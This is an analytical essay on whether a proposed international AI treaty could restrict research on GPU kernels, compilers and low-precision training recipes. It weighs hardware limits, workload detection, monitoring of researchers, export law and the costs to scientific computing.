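The greater drawback of controlling only large runs is that small ones can still use every improvement. Scher and colleagues want to restrict research because they fear that small, unmonitored clusters will become sufficient for dangerous training. A rule based on scale avoids nearly all harm to other fields, but it does not address that risk.

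### Limits on number formats inside chips

A government could also restrict the hardware. Article VII of the November 2025 draft would let the treaty's technical body limit the numerical precision of chips, with the explicit aim of distinguishing AI from non-AI workloads. The draft does not specify which number formats to restrict, but the obvious version would block the low-precision ones.

Limiting some chips to FP64 could separate AI uses from dense FP64 work quite well. An H100 multiplies matrices at up to 67 teraflops in FP64, compared with about 2,000 in FP8. The 16 H100s that need 7.3 days for 10^22 operations in FP8 would need about seven months in FP64, while scientific programs that already run in FP64 would be unaffected.

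But GROMACS and ECMWF's weather model do much of their work in FP32, so a usable rule would have to allow that format too, and AI training would then slow down less. Scientific and AI uses are even harder to separate on newer chips, which get most of their FP64 matrix speed from emulation in short formats. Without emulation, a B200 would lose three quarters of that speed and a Rubin GPU about five sixths, and a B300 has very little FP64 hardware. The rule would therefore hurt scientists most on the chips that NVIDIA now sells to both AI companies and laboratories.

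Developers could also recover part of the lost speed by combining several short multiplications into one long one, the reverse of the Ozaki scheme. To multiply both 3 and 5 by 7, a program can compute 3,005 × 7 = 21,035 and read off 21 and 35.

The closest precedent for a limit by number format is NVIDIA's H800. According to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), this chip, which NVIDIA designed to meet US export rules, had reduced FP64 performance as well as slower links. The FP64 reduction mattered to scientists but hardly at all to AI developers such as DeepSeek, the opposite of what an AI restriction would aim for. The case shows a manufacturer can sell one design with different speeds in different formats, at least for newly made chips.

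The export rules use the same formula for every number format. They score a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits per operation, and the October 2022 rule set the threshold at 4,800. An A100 scores 312 × 16 = 4,992 in FP16. The MI430X would score 288 × 64 = 18,432 on its projected FP64 speed alone, so regulators cannot use the score to distinguish scientific chips from AI chips.

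Article VII would also allow limits on the links between chips, because training on many chips moves far more data between them than running a finished model does. Such limits would affect simulations too large for one GPU, such as those that spread a Fourier transform over several, but not simulations that fit on one.

### Throttles that respond to memory use

*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026), from a Princeton team, proposes a finer control. The proposed circuits would slow a chip only when they receive a trusted signal, for example because an AI system is misbehaving. They would act on the L2 cache, a fast on-chip memory that all the multiprocessors share, and on each multiprocessor's own shared memory.

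The team simulated an A100 running optimised matrix kernels for language models and cut one resource at a time, to as little as an eighth. Shrinking the L2 cache slowed prompt processing by up to 80 per cent, because its large multiplications reuse data held in the cache, but hardly affected text generation, which reuses little. Making the cache respond eight times as slowly cut the speed of text generation by 80 per cent and left prompt processing almost unchanged. The team decided against changes to the clock speed as a main tool because they slow every kind of program.

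Ma and Forzani describe the method as workload-selective, with minimal impact on the rest of the chip. But their circuits distinguish kernels by how they use memory. A large multiplication in a dense linear solver reuses data much as prompt processing does, so a smaller cache would presumably slow it too. Slow cache responses could also affect a scientific kernel that does little arithmetic between loads. The throttle would have little effect on scientists if it were turned on only in emergencies, but as a permanent limit on AI it would affect any program with similar memory use.

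### Telling workloads apart

The operator of a computing centre could instead monitor what each GPU is doing and restrict only AI training. Researchers have worked on this kind of classification for years, often to help run computing centres. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022) aimed to help operators spot programs poorly suited to the hardware they run on, in a setting where deep learning shares machines with fluid dynamics code written in C and Fortran.

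The simplest signal is electricity use, which data centres already measure. Large training runs draw high power steadily for weeks, but Ansari warns that power alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation, molecular dynamics or financial modelling, and that nobody has published false positive rates for such a test. Another proposed signal is the share of instructions that are multiply-and-add steps. It should separate AI from a database query, but a dense linear solver consists almost entirely of the same steps.

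Classifiers that combine several signals do better. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) cites one that reached 95 per cent accuracy on AI workloads with ten different model architectures, but cautions that researchers had mostly run the workloads themselves, with more uniform software and data than real customers would use. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed as an open question whether one can reliably sort computing into training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work.

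The best results so far are from Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. Their method uses nine readings that NVIDIA's GPUs already provide, including power draw, temperature, memory use and clock speed:

1. Software records the nine readings once a second, without access to the program, its data or the model.
2. It summarises each 30-second stretch in features such as average power and how regularly the readings rise and fall.
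3. A set of 400 decision trees, trained on labelled examples, estimates the probability that the GPU is training a model.

Training stands out partly because it needs a backward pass, which works out how to change each weight and takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. The team collected 867 runs of training, 352 of inference and 185 of other work on nine GPU models. The classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2 per cent accuracy. For undisguised work, it was also over 99 per cent accurate on each GPU model when that model was left out of its training data.

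These totals overstate the evidence on scientific computing. Only 65 of the 185 other runs were scientific computing, including Fourier transforms and simulations of many bodies under mutual forces, and 36 were rendering or video processing. The false positive rate was 3.06 per cent per stretch, but it may differ for scientific work because the comparison group also included inference. At that rate, a 24-hour simulation would produce about 88 false alarms in 2,880 stretches. An operator would have to judge whole jobs instead of single stretches, or require a higher probability before raising an alarm, which would miss more training.

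Some scientific work does involve training a model, as in Apax, and Mitsuba's backward pass through a renderer may look like training to such a classifier. The November version of Article VIII would permit much of this work, so correctly detecting that a GPU is training a model would still not show whether the user had broken a rule.

The method also identifies only what a chip is running. It could support a restriction based on scale of use, where the regulated act is a training run. It would help little in restricting kernel research, because a programmer who times matrix kernels for six hours on one A6000 is not training anything.

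### NVIDIA's limit on cryptocurrency mining

NVIDIA has already tried to slow a single use of its GPUs. In early 2021, cryptocurrency miners were buying so many gaming cards that players struggled to find any. That February, NVIDIA released its RTX 3060 with a reduced speed for mining Ethereum. In May, Smith (2021) reported in *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080* that the company was adding the same limit to new RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards.

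Nvidia's Wuebbling explained in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* that the limit applied only to newly made cards, which would carry a "Lite Hash Rate" label. The limit was meant to halve mining speed. By then, some users had already found ways to partly bypass the RTX 3060's limiter, according to Techgage's *NVIDIA to Limit Crypto Hashing Rate of Newly Manufactured RTX 3080*.

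Ethereum mining was unusually easy to target because every miner ran the same fixed calculation, which makes 64 scattered reads of 128 bytes from a table of several gigabytes for each attempt. Games and simulations did not need that exact calculation, so NVIDIA could restrict it with little risk to its other customers. AI training has no equally distinctive calculation, since its main operation is the GEMM that solvers and shaders also use. A list of permitted uses would also soon be out of date because, as Wuebbling noted, users keep finding new applications for programmable GPUs, from weather simulation to deep learning.

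### The case for a narrow rule

The most workable restriction on this software would probably cover only attention kernels and recipes for training in 8 bits or fewer. Officials could easily recognise both without relying on what developers declare. *Mind the Gap* is therefore too pessimistic about them, even if it is right about GEMM and compilers.

The harm to other fields would be small. AlphaFold uses attention to predict the shapes of proteins, and some image upscalers in games use it too. Since 1964, statisticians have used nearly the same calculation, called kernel regression, which predicts a value as a weighted average of known values and gives nearer ones more weight. Most of these users could keep today's GPU kernels, which are already fast. A ban on FP8 recipes would mainly affect people who train neural networks, and scientists among them could still use BF16.

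The recipes also matter to anyone who wants to limit training on small clusters. An H100 does about twice as many operations a second in FP8 as in BF16, so 16 H100s that would take two years to do 10^24 operations in FP8 would take four years in BF16. Blackwell chips have a four-bit format that is twice as fast as FP8. Nobody can withdraw the FP8 recipes already published, but a rule could still slow the move to four bits.

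A rule on attention kernels would achieve less. In a standard transformer, the design behind most language models, each token is represented by a list of d numbers. In each layer, applying the ordinary weight matrices takes about 12d² multiplications per token, 4d² in the attention step and 8d² in the step after it. The fused attention kernel adds about 2dn, where n is the average number of earlier tokens each token attends to. With d = 4,096 and n = 4,096, this comes to 2d², one seventh of the total. If running time is proportional to the number of operations, doubling the attention kernel's speed would make training only 1.08 times as fast. The kernel's share of running time grows with longer texts, and it is larger in practice when the kernel is slow, as the plain PyTorch version was.

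The other six sevenths are GEMMs, which the rule would not cover. That omission matters little on current chips, where cuBLAS has little speed left to gain. It would matter more whenever a new chip comes out, because NVIDIA's engineers then have to write the matrix kernels again.

The rule would also leave compilers, autotuning and communication between GPUs untouched, and work on these can replace much of what it restricts. If nobody could publish a faster attention kernel, an engineer could still improve the general fusion rules and the search for good settings, which is how Ringlein and colleagues made their kernel competitive. Users could then compile a plain attention program and get much of the same speed. To prevent this, the rule would have to cover compiler passes, which also serve heat-flow models, tensor trains and games.

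## Could a restriction on this research be enforced?

Inspectors can enforce a rule only if violations leave evidence. Secretly enriching uranium takes a large plant and thousands of centrifuges, but speeding up an attention kernel takes a GPU and the vendor's toolkit, which an engineer who simulates airflow may also have. Even a narrow rule on attention kernels and 8-bit training recipes would be hard to police, though recipes leave far more evidence than kernels do.

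### How much hardware the research needs

MIRI's draft treaty would let anybody own up to 16 H100s without declaring them, so it matters whether researchers can do this work within that limit. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025), who works at MIRI, listed 36 innovations that went into Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two language models whose developers published many details of their training. For each innovation, Barnett estimated the number of operations used to train all the models in the paper that introduced it, and the combined speed of the hardware. The original transformer paper, for example, used one machine with eight P100 GPUs, and its training runs add up to 4 × 10^19 operations.

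Barnett then counted how many of the 36 innovations would have been possible under a cap. Limiting every researcher to eight H100s would have ruled out only about half. So would limiting total operations to the amount used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. The hardware result is based on only the 23 innovations for which Barnett's appendix gives a hardware figure, and 13 of those used less than eight H100s.

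Sixteen of the 36 are systems work by Barnett's categories. Nine spread training over many chips, and seven make each training step more efficient. Thirteen of the 16 give mathematically the same result as the method they replaced, and the other three change number formats. The table shows seven examples, with hardware converted at Barnett's rough rate of 1,000 teraflops per H100.

| Innovation | Purpose | Hardware, in H100s | Operations in training runs |
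|---|---|---|---|
| Warp specialization (2014) | Gives the warps in a thread block different jobs | 0.005 | Negligible |
| Memory-saving attention (2021) | Computes attention piece by piece | 0.12 | 2 × 10^18 |
| FlashAttention (2022) | Tiles and fuses attention | 2.5 | 6 × 10^20 |
| LLM.int8() (2022) | Runs finished models in 8 bits | 1.2 | 1.4 × 10^21 |
| FP8-LM (2023) | Recipe for training in FP8 | 16 | 1.1 × 10^23 |
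| Breadth-first pipelines (2022) | Spreads training over chips | 8 | Negligible |
| PTD-P (2021) | Spreads training over chips | 480 | Negligible |

The kernel techniques in the first three rows each needed less than three H100s. Warp specialization comes from a compiler for combustion chemistry that Bauer, Treichler and Aiken tested on hardware far slower than a current gaming card. A decade later, DeepSeek used the technique in the kernels that move data between its GPUs. An official screening AI research in 2014 would have had no reason to look at the compiler work.

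Kernel work needs little hardware because it needs no training run. If a new kernel does the same calculation as the old one, an engineer can compare the two outputs in seconds. An FP8 recipe changes the results of the calculation, so researchers have to train models with it to show that the models still learn. FP8-LM took about 170 times as many operations as FlashAttention. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 16 H100s would need about 11 weeks to do the operations in FP8-LM, so inspectors would have much more to notice.

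Research on software that spreads training over many chips can also be detected, because researchers have to run the software on many chips to measure its speed. The nine innovations of this kind used between five and 480 H100s. Monitoring large clusters under a treaty would probably detect much of this research.

The kernel papers described earlier used even less hardware than FlashAttention. Tariq and colleagues tuned their matrix kernel mainly on one A6000, which has about a sixth of an H100's speed in FP16. Under the draft treaty, anybody could own about a hundred such cards without declaring them. The results also don't need to be confirmed at scale, because a kernel that is fast on one GPU is equally fast on each GPU in a large cluster. Scher points out that many other AI ideas work in small experiments but fail in large ones, so researchers need more chips to confirm them, which makes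 the researchers easier to detect.

Barnett counted only published successes, so actual hardware use, including failed experiments, was higher. But researchers under a cap would economise, and some could run a small cluster for longer. Barnett also left out closed models and everything after the main training run. The hardware behind the innovations roughly doubled each year, and if that continues, the median will be about 1,000 H100s in 2028. A cap could then slow progress. This trend probably matters little for kernels, since one chip is still enough to time a kernel.

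Scher, who uses Barnett's result, considers a cluster of eight H100s small enough to be effectively undetectable. He knows of no method that could reliably find every such cluster in the world.

### The people to watch

If the hardware is too small to find, governments can watch the people who have the skills. The draft treaty's Article IX would have inspectors interview researchers who used to do restricted work and keep track of where they are employed. If Anyone Builds It's *Research Restriction Verification*, the matching article on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, would track their whereabouts too. How practical this is depends on how many people it covers. Scher and colleagues give these estimates:

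| Group | Estimated size | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People critical to frontier models | Hundreds | The head of an Amazon AI laboratory put the number he would trust to develop a frontier model below 150 |
| Technical staff of leading AI companies | 5,000 | Six model reports list 2,708 contributors, and several companies publish no lists |
| Attendees of top AI conferences | 70,000 | Estimate |
| Employees of AI hardware companies | 1 million | Total workforces of firms such as Samsung, TSMC and NVIDIA |
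| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions to tens of millions | Hugging Face, for example, had 8 million users |

Scher considers tens of thousands of people a reasonable overall figure for frontier AI research. The table has no row for kernel and compiler engineers. Some of them are among the 5,000, and others are a small part of the million at hardware companies, most of whom have never written a kernel. Many are in neither group, such as the developers of LAPIS at Sandia National Laboratories and the programmers whom the game company Valve pays to work on AMD's Vulkan driver.

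A register of AI researchers would miss many people who can write fast kernels. Registering all GPU programmers instead would cover the developers of GROMACS and programmers at most of the world's weather centres. Probably few people today can write kernels that outperform a vendor's own library, but a regulator couldn't identify them by where they work.

Scher and colleagues also suggest paying people to stay in permitted work. Their precedent is the International Science and Technology Center, set up in 1994 to give Soviet weapons scientists peaceful jobs. Kernel engineers would be easier to place, because simulation groups and game studios already want them. But in these jobs they would still be improving software that AI developers can also use.

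### Inspecting declared organisations

Of the 28 mechanisms in Scher's catalogue, eight are for uncovering covert projects, 12 for organisations that have declared themselves, five for chips that inspectors already monitor, and three for stopping dangerous models and knowledge from spreading. This breakdown doesn't show whether the mechanisms would work for kernels.

For declared organisations, his first choice is code review by AI. Software would screen all research and production code and report only what bears on compliance, such as the presence of a new training algorithm, so inspectors would not need to see trade secrets. This should work for FP8 recipes and attention kernels, which a reviewer can recognise from their mathematics. It would not work for a new fusion rule in XLA or a better tiling scheme for GEMM, because nothing in the code ties either to language models. Google's engineers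 search for faster settings every day, so such cases would come up constantly.

Inspectors would also need proof that the review covered all the code, and the reviewing AI would have to resist attempts to mislead it. Triton, XLA and LLVM avoid the first problem because they are developed in public, where anybody can read each change. NVIDIA would have to open its closed libraries to the reviewers.

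Full-time auditors could help with the cases that code review can't settle. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978, and now has two at each. The draft treaty proposes auditors for projects that are hard to distinguish from restricted research, and NVIDIA's library teams would qualify. Perhaps a dozen companies design the important chips, so a fairly small staff could cover them. An auditor can ask engineers which customer wanted a speed-up and which program they used to measure it. Often, though, the engineers could truthfully name both a language model and a simulation.

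A restriction could also require researchers to submit results for approval before publishing them. Reviewers could easily have recognised the first FlashAttention paper as AI work. Approval would be harder to apply to open compilers, because their developers publish proposed changes for others to test and criticise before adding them to the project. Scher accepts that this practice would have to change for high-risk work. Reviewers might hold back LLVM changes that also serve ordinary C++ programs.

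He also proposes that organisations register research plans in advance, mainly to prevent accidental violations. He admits that the later effects of research are hard to predict, and warp specialization is a good example.

Testing finished models for unexplained gains in ability, another of the 12 mechanisms, would reveal almost nothing about kernels, because a faster kernel that does the same arithmetic produces the same model in less time. A gain would appear only if the developer used the time saved to train a larger model.

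### Gains that arrive in a library update

In an update to CUDA 12.6, NVIDIA released a version of cuBLAS that multiplies BF16 matrices faster. Every training program that calls the library speeds up once its owner installs such a release. The owner has done no research, and the same release may fix a bug that affects chemists. The individual gains can also be small, yet ten updates to libraries, compilers and drivers that each add 3 per cent make a program 1.34 times as fast.

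The most promising mechanism for this case is code inspection, which Scher considers especially valuable against covert projects. Anybody who trains a model on a monitored cluster would submit all the code, and inspectors would check that its methods were either already known or irrelevant to frontier AI. They would find a new FP8 recipe or a hand-written attention kernel in that code, but they would miss the cuBLAS improvement, because the program calls the same function by the same name as before. To catch it, inspectors would have to record the version of every library, compiler and driver and compare it with an approved list.

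They may be able to check that record independently. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its recent papers describes research by Naci Cankaya on repeating an AI model's calculations exactly on a second machine. Chips round after most additions, so the order of the additions affects the result. On a calculator that keeps two digits, adding 0.04 to 1.0 twice gives 1.0 each time, but adding the two small numbers first gives 0.08, and the total becomes 1.1. Cankaya found that most of the seemingly random variation between runs comes from how a developer sets up the hardware and software. An auditor who knows the setup can reproduce the outputs exactly, even on different hardware, and the differences can also be used to identify the setup.

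A new kernel often adds numbers in a new order, so an auditor could probably notice that a developer's software differs from the approved version. However, Cankaya studied running finished models, not training, and a kernel that adds in the same order but loads its data sooner would give identical digits. Different digits would show only that the software had changed, so the auditor would still have to find out whether the change was allowed.

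An approved list also delays repairs. A fix for a compiler bug that silently produces wrong numbers would have to wait for approval, unless the reviewers gave bug fixes priority.

The review covers only chips that inspectors know about. Scher concedes that it cannot stop a project that both develops and uses a method in a secret data centre. He considers such data centres the hardest problem for any ban on AI research.

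### Work that nobody declares

Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence gathering to be the best ways of finding covert projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has awarded more than $2 billion since 2010. Under the draft treaty, non-disclosure agreements would not bind whistleblowers, and governments would offer asylum to informants and their families.

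Whistleblowers are useful when several people know about a violation and recognise it as one. A covert training project needs a team, and somebody on it may be worried about the risks. But one person can write a matrix kernel, and colleagues who saw it would have no particular reason to think it illegal. Whistleblowers would therefore expose kernel research mainly when it was part of a larger project.

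Short-notice inspections have the same problem. The draft treaty would give inspectors access to a suspected site within 24 hours, but only if the Executive Council agreed by consensus, and normally no more than 20 times a year in any one country. That may be enough inspections to investigate suspicious data centres, but it is far too few to look for research that fits on a workstation.

Monitoring publications would work better, because kernel developers publish a great deal. The International Atomic Energy Agency systematically collects open scientific literature to help it detect nuclear programmes.

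A ban would discourage people even where detection is weak, because research could become a crime under the treaty, companies would stop funding it, and most researchers want a legal job. Scher informally estimates that total effort on frontier AI research would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its level before the agreement. He calls the figure speculative and says it depends on how credible enforcement is. A reduction of that size would leave the equivalent of 50 to 500 of the 5,000 technical staff at leading companies.

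The estimate is plausible for research that only AI companies want, but it probably overstates the effect on kernels, because much of that work would remain legal. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 engineers write fast kernels, 700 of them for AI. If the restriction cut the AI group to between 1 and 10 per cent of its size, 7 to 70 of those engineers would remain, and the other 300 would carry on. Total effort would fall only to between 31 and 37 per cent of its original level, and AI developers could use a good part of the results. Any substantial group of legal users would limit the fall in this way. The restriction would also be less credible for kernels, since engineers who know how little evidence a kernel leaves have less reason to fear detection.

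### What US law allows

Governments that signed the treaty would need domestic laws to restrict their own researchers. Scher and colleagues suggest export controls as one possible basis in the United States. These controls restrict sending listed software and know-how abroad or sharing them with foreign nationals inside the country, so they would not ban research that Americans did among themselves. They also exempt most of this work.

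eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, the current text of the main exemption, covers software that is available to the public without restrictions on passing it on, for instance because somebody has posted it on the internet. Triton, XLA, LLVM and FlashAttention should all qualify. cuBLAS probably does not, since NVIDIA's licence limits how users may distribute it. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, from the agency that runs the controls, explains that software can fall under the regulations and still need no licence for export.

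Another exemption covers fundamental research, which is work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly, and for which they have accepted no restrictions for commercial or security reasons. This definition is quoted in *Fundamental Research*, guidance from SLAC, a US national laboratory. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, research intended for publication qualifies even if no journal accepts it. Most university research on kernels would meet this definition.

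Federal policy further protects such research when the government funds it. UIDP's *Contract Accord 7*, a guide to research contracts between universities and companies, quotes the policy that classification is the way to control fundamental research for national security. Any other restriction needs a basis in statute. Under this policy, a university could freely publish a federally funded attention kernel unless the government classified it or Congress passed a new law restricting it.

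The government could add an exception for AI kernels to the rule, which already has two. Published encryption software stays under the regulations unless it meets special conditions, and so do files that a machine can use directly to make a gun. The encryption rules led to a long court case, and a rule on kernels would raise similar legal questions.

Until 1996, United States export rules treated encryption software as a weapon. IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice* recounts that in June 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, submitted an encryption program named Snuffle and papers explaining it to the State Department. The department required a licence, and Bernstein sued. A district court found that the rules violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech, and in May 1999 a three-judge Ninth Circuit panel agreed by two votes to one. The panel's opinion,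 *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), described the rules as a licensing scheme for publication. American courts are especially hostile to such schemes, known as prior restraints, because they let officials decide in advance what people may publish.

According to LexPlug's summary for law students, *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, the panel's main objections were that officials had boundless discretion and that applicants were not guaranteed a prompt decision or review by a judge. The dissenting judge argued that encryption source code mainly serves to control a computer, and that description fits a GPU kernel at least as well.

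That September the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case with more judges and withdrew the panel's opinion. The government relaxed its rules on published encryption code in January 2000, and the larger court never ruled on the question. That April, another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code, but it left the validity of the export rules to a lower court. The entry *Bernstein v. United States Department of States* in MTSU's free speech encyclopedia still treats the 1997 district court ruling as the leading case on encryption and the First Amendment.

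It is therefore fairly well established that source code can be protected speech, but the Bernstein panel took no position on compiled code, the form in which NVIDIA ships cuBLAS. The courts have not decided whether the government may still require a licence when the danger is great enough, and the law on nuclear secrets has not settled the question. US law treats information on the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anybody produces it, even outside government. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could consider the rule.

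Reviewing kernel papers before publication would resemble the scheme Bernstein challenged. The draft treaty would let officials interpret the categories of restricted research and change them over time, which comes close to the discretion the panel criticised. Written criteria, short deadlines and a right of appeal would make the review easier to defend in court. A rule on what software can be used in large monitored training runs should be easier to defend than review of papers, because it restricts the use of machines and leaves people free to publish.

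### Vendors as enforcers

Chip makers already control the assembler, the closed libraries and support for new chips, so governments might ask them to enforce a restriction. Scher's catalogue describes a similar approach for hardware. Inspectors could work with Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, which sell chip design software, and with the few factories that make the most advanced chips, to check that no new AI chip resulted from banned research.

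For kernels, vendors would help most with version approval. NVIDIA could submit each cuBLAS release to the reviewers and publish a digital fingerprint of the approved files, which inspectors would compare with the files on a monitored cluster. Reviewers could then check updates with the vendor instead of asking thousands of users what they had installed.

Having drivers block unapproved kernels would be a much worse idea. Scientists write their own kernels, and GROMACS depends on one such kernel. Compilers also constantly produce new ones. XLA recompiles whenever an array's shape changes, and Ringlein and colleagues' autotuner chose from up to a thousand variants for each shape. No official could approve all these kernels individually. Approving whole compilers would be more manageable, but it would allow every kernel they generated.

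Scher also considers chips that run only approved AI models. The closest precedent he cites is copy protection on films and music, which he notes has a poor track record. Even a lock that worked would not restrict kernel research, because approved models also run faster on better kernels.

Chip vendors have reasons to enforce a restriction reluctantly, since faster software helps them sell chips and they do much of the research they would be policing. Auditors inside the companies would reduce this conflict of interest, but they could not oversee how chips already sold are used.

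### AI systems that write kernels

These estimates of how many people to watch assume that people do the research. AI already does some of it for kernels, as Tariq and colleagues' language model and Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve have both made kernels faster. Kernels suit this approach because a program can check whether a kernel's output is correct and measure how long it takes to run.

Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time a treaty takes effect. Engineers would then need less skill, so the number of people to monitor could grow from thousands of specialists towards the millions with basic knowledge. Software is also easy to copy, and small models run on consumer hardware. Scher argues that a banned project now needs both expertise and computing power but would later need only computing power. One GPU may provide enough computing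 power for kernel research.

Inspectors could record everything an AI model does with fewer legal and moral objections than if they recorded everything a person does. AI companies already screen requests for help with prohibited activities. Scher thinks they could easily add AI research to the list, although proving to foreign inspectors that the screening covers everything would be hard. But requests for kernels would be hard to screen, because a fluid engineer and an AI developer can ask for a faster matrix multiplication in the same words. Companies also cannot screen requests to models that people run on their own machines.

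Governments could instead limit the models themselves. Scher's example is a rule that caps code at 5 per cent of a model's training data and sets a maximum score on tests of AI research skill. He cautions that nobody can yet establish an upper limit on what a model can do. A model trained on so little code would probably be worse at writing attention kernels, and also at helping a scientist move an old Fortran simulation to a GPU. In that respect, the rule could harm other fields more than a ban on the kernels would.

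## Would governments and researchers accept it?

A government would accept limits on kernels, compilers and training methods only if it thought leaving them unrestricted was more dangerous. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea. They defend it by pointing to the pace of algorithmic progress, but that argument is much stronger for training methods than for kernels.

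### The argument from algorithmic progress

A treaty that caps only computing power leaves developers free to find better training methods. Scher and colleagues base their case on a threefold fall each year in the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability. The table applies that rate to a run of 10^24 operations, the draft treaty's upper limit, again assuming H100s running in FP8 at half of peak speed.

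| Years of further progress | Operations needed to match today's 10^24 run | Time on 16 H100s | Time on one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 2 years | 32 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 8 months | 11 years |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 81 days | 3.6 years |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 27 days | 14 months |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 9 days | 5 months |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 3 days | 7 weeks |

After a little over four years, a run as capable as today's prohibited ones would need fewer than 10^22 operations, the level at which monitoring starts. To keep the same control, the treaty would have to lower its limit on undeclared clusters from 16 H100s to about five after one year and to fewer than two after two years. An H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PCs, according to MIRI, so the limit would shrink to a single home computer in 3.5 to 4.6 years. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could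 monitor home computers, think it would be wrong to try, and would rather restrict the research.

They also worry about sudden jumps in efficiency. By one estimate they cite, the transformer design alone cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of average progress. Another such jump could come with little warning, and methods unlike today's neural networks might need far less computing power.

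The threefold figure is uncertain. It is based on *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), in which Ho and colleagues found that the computing power needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14. The hundredfold fall from 10^24 to 10^22 would take almost eight years at the slow end of that range and less than three at the fast end. Laboratories also had more chips for experiments every year during the period studied. A treaty would take most of those chips away, so progress would probably slow even without a research ban. But Barnett found that half of the innovations behind two leading models needed little hardware, which suggests that progress would not stop.

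Faster kernels are not part of this trend, and their effect is limited. Going from half of peak speed to full speed would double a cluster's output once, equivalent to less than eight months of algorithmic progress at a threefold gain per year. Using a number format half as long would about double output again on chips with hardware for it. A fast kernel can also make a new method practical, as FlashAttention did for long texts, but the case for restricting kernels is still much weaker than the case for restricting training methods.

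### Who would lose and who might gain

Recent budgets and plans show how much governments have invested in the machines and software that a restriction would affect.

| Government | Document or budget | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Genesis Mission executive order, November 2025 | An AI platform for science that links the national laboratories' supercomputers and data |
| United States | National Nuclear Security Administration's request for fiscal year 2026 | About $25 billion for nuclear weapons work, including simulation |
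| United States | AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Open-source AI, and exports of American chips and software as a package |
| China | Communist Party's recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan, October 2025 | "Extraordinary measures" for breakthroughs in chips, basic software and other core technologies |
| European Union | DARE project, from March 2025 | €240 million for European processors and the software to run on them |
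| United Kingdom | Spending Review, June 2025 | Up to £750 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh |
| Japan | Plans for FugakuNEXT, August 2025 | A successor to Fugaku that adds NVIDIA GPUs |

**Supercomputing programmes.** Under the draft treaty, nearly every large GPU supercomputer would become a declared facility with inspectors, even if it never trained a language model. The Genesis Mission would pose another problem, because the order calls for "scientific foundation models", large networks that researchers can adapt to many tasks. A model that serves many sciences falls between the specific applications that Article VIII permits and the general-purpose AI that it restricts.

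**Weapons laboratories.** Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory uses El Capitan mainly to simulate nuclear weapons, which the United States no longer tests. The US government would be very unlikely to let Chinese inspectors watch those calculations. Article VII therefore allows automated checks and less physical access at sensitive sites. Scher and colleagues recognise that militaries may not want any monitoring, and that special treatment could make the treaty look unfair. Their draft also requires operators to switch off AI chips that inspectors cannot adequately verify, which a weapons laboratory would find very hard to accept.

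Weather services would lose little from a rule on attention kernels and FP8 recipes, since their traditional models use neither. But they now use AI too. In February 2025, ECMWF began running a neural network, AIFS, alongside its physical model. Article VIII lists climate modelling as a permitted application, and weather forecasting would presumably count too. The main risk for these services is that approval of new library versions would delay a speed-up or a bug fix.

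**States that want to escape CUDA.** A freeze on kernel research would preserve the current performance gaps between vendors' software. Suppose that when the rule starts, NVIDIA's matrix kernels run at 85 per cent of peak speed and a competitor's at 50 per cent. Until the rule ended, the competitor would need 1.7 times as many chips of the same peak speed to do the same work. Much of this burden would fall on China because Huawei's CANN is less mature than CUDA. The EU's DARE project would have the same problem because its processors still lack most of the libraries they need. A treaty could let every vendor tune its kernels up to an agreed share of peak speed, which inspectors could measure, but Article VIII has no such allowance.

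Chip makers would lose the most revenue. Article VIII would restrict the design of more efficient AI chips, and Article VI would let the treaty's council cap the number of AI chips produced each year. NVIDIA might gain something from a freeze on kernels, because its closed libraries would face less competition from open ones.

Open-source developers would have little to gain. Article VIII would forbid member countries from assisting prohibited research, including by hosting, teaching or publishing it. The developers of Triton and LLVM live in many countries and share their code on public servers. If one of them posted a prohibited kernel, both the country where she lives and the country hosting the server might have to act.

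The treaty's members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to countries outside it, and Article VI would also require authorisation for sales of other advanced chips. A country that stayed out might therefore struggle to buy ordinary processors for its weather centre. Scher and colleagues intend access to chips to be a reason to join.

Some groups could benefit. Countries far behind in AI would stop falling further behind, which might matter more to them than the loss of faster kernels. Scientists might find GPUs cheaper if AI companies bought fewer, and vendors would have more reason to compete for buyers who need FP64. But lower sales would leave vendors with less money to develop new chips and libraries.

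### Objections and replies

Scher and colleagues answer the objection to banning research by saying that a halt requires a ban, and they hope the harm outside AI will be negligible. This is a good answer for research that only AI developers want, but a weaker one for GEMM and compilers, which contribute little to the threefold trend and are barely protected by the exemption for specific applications.

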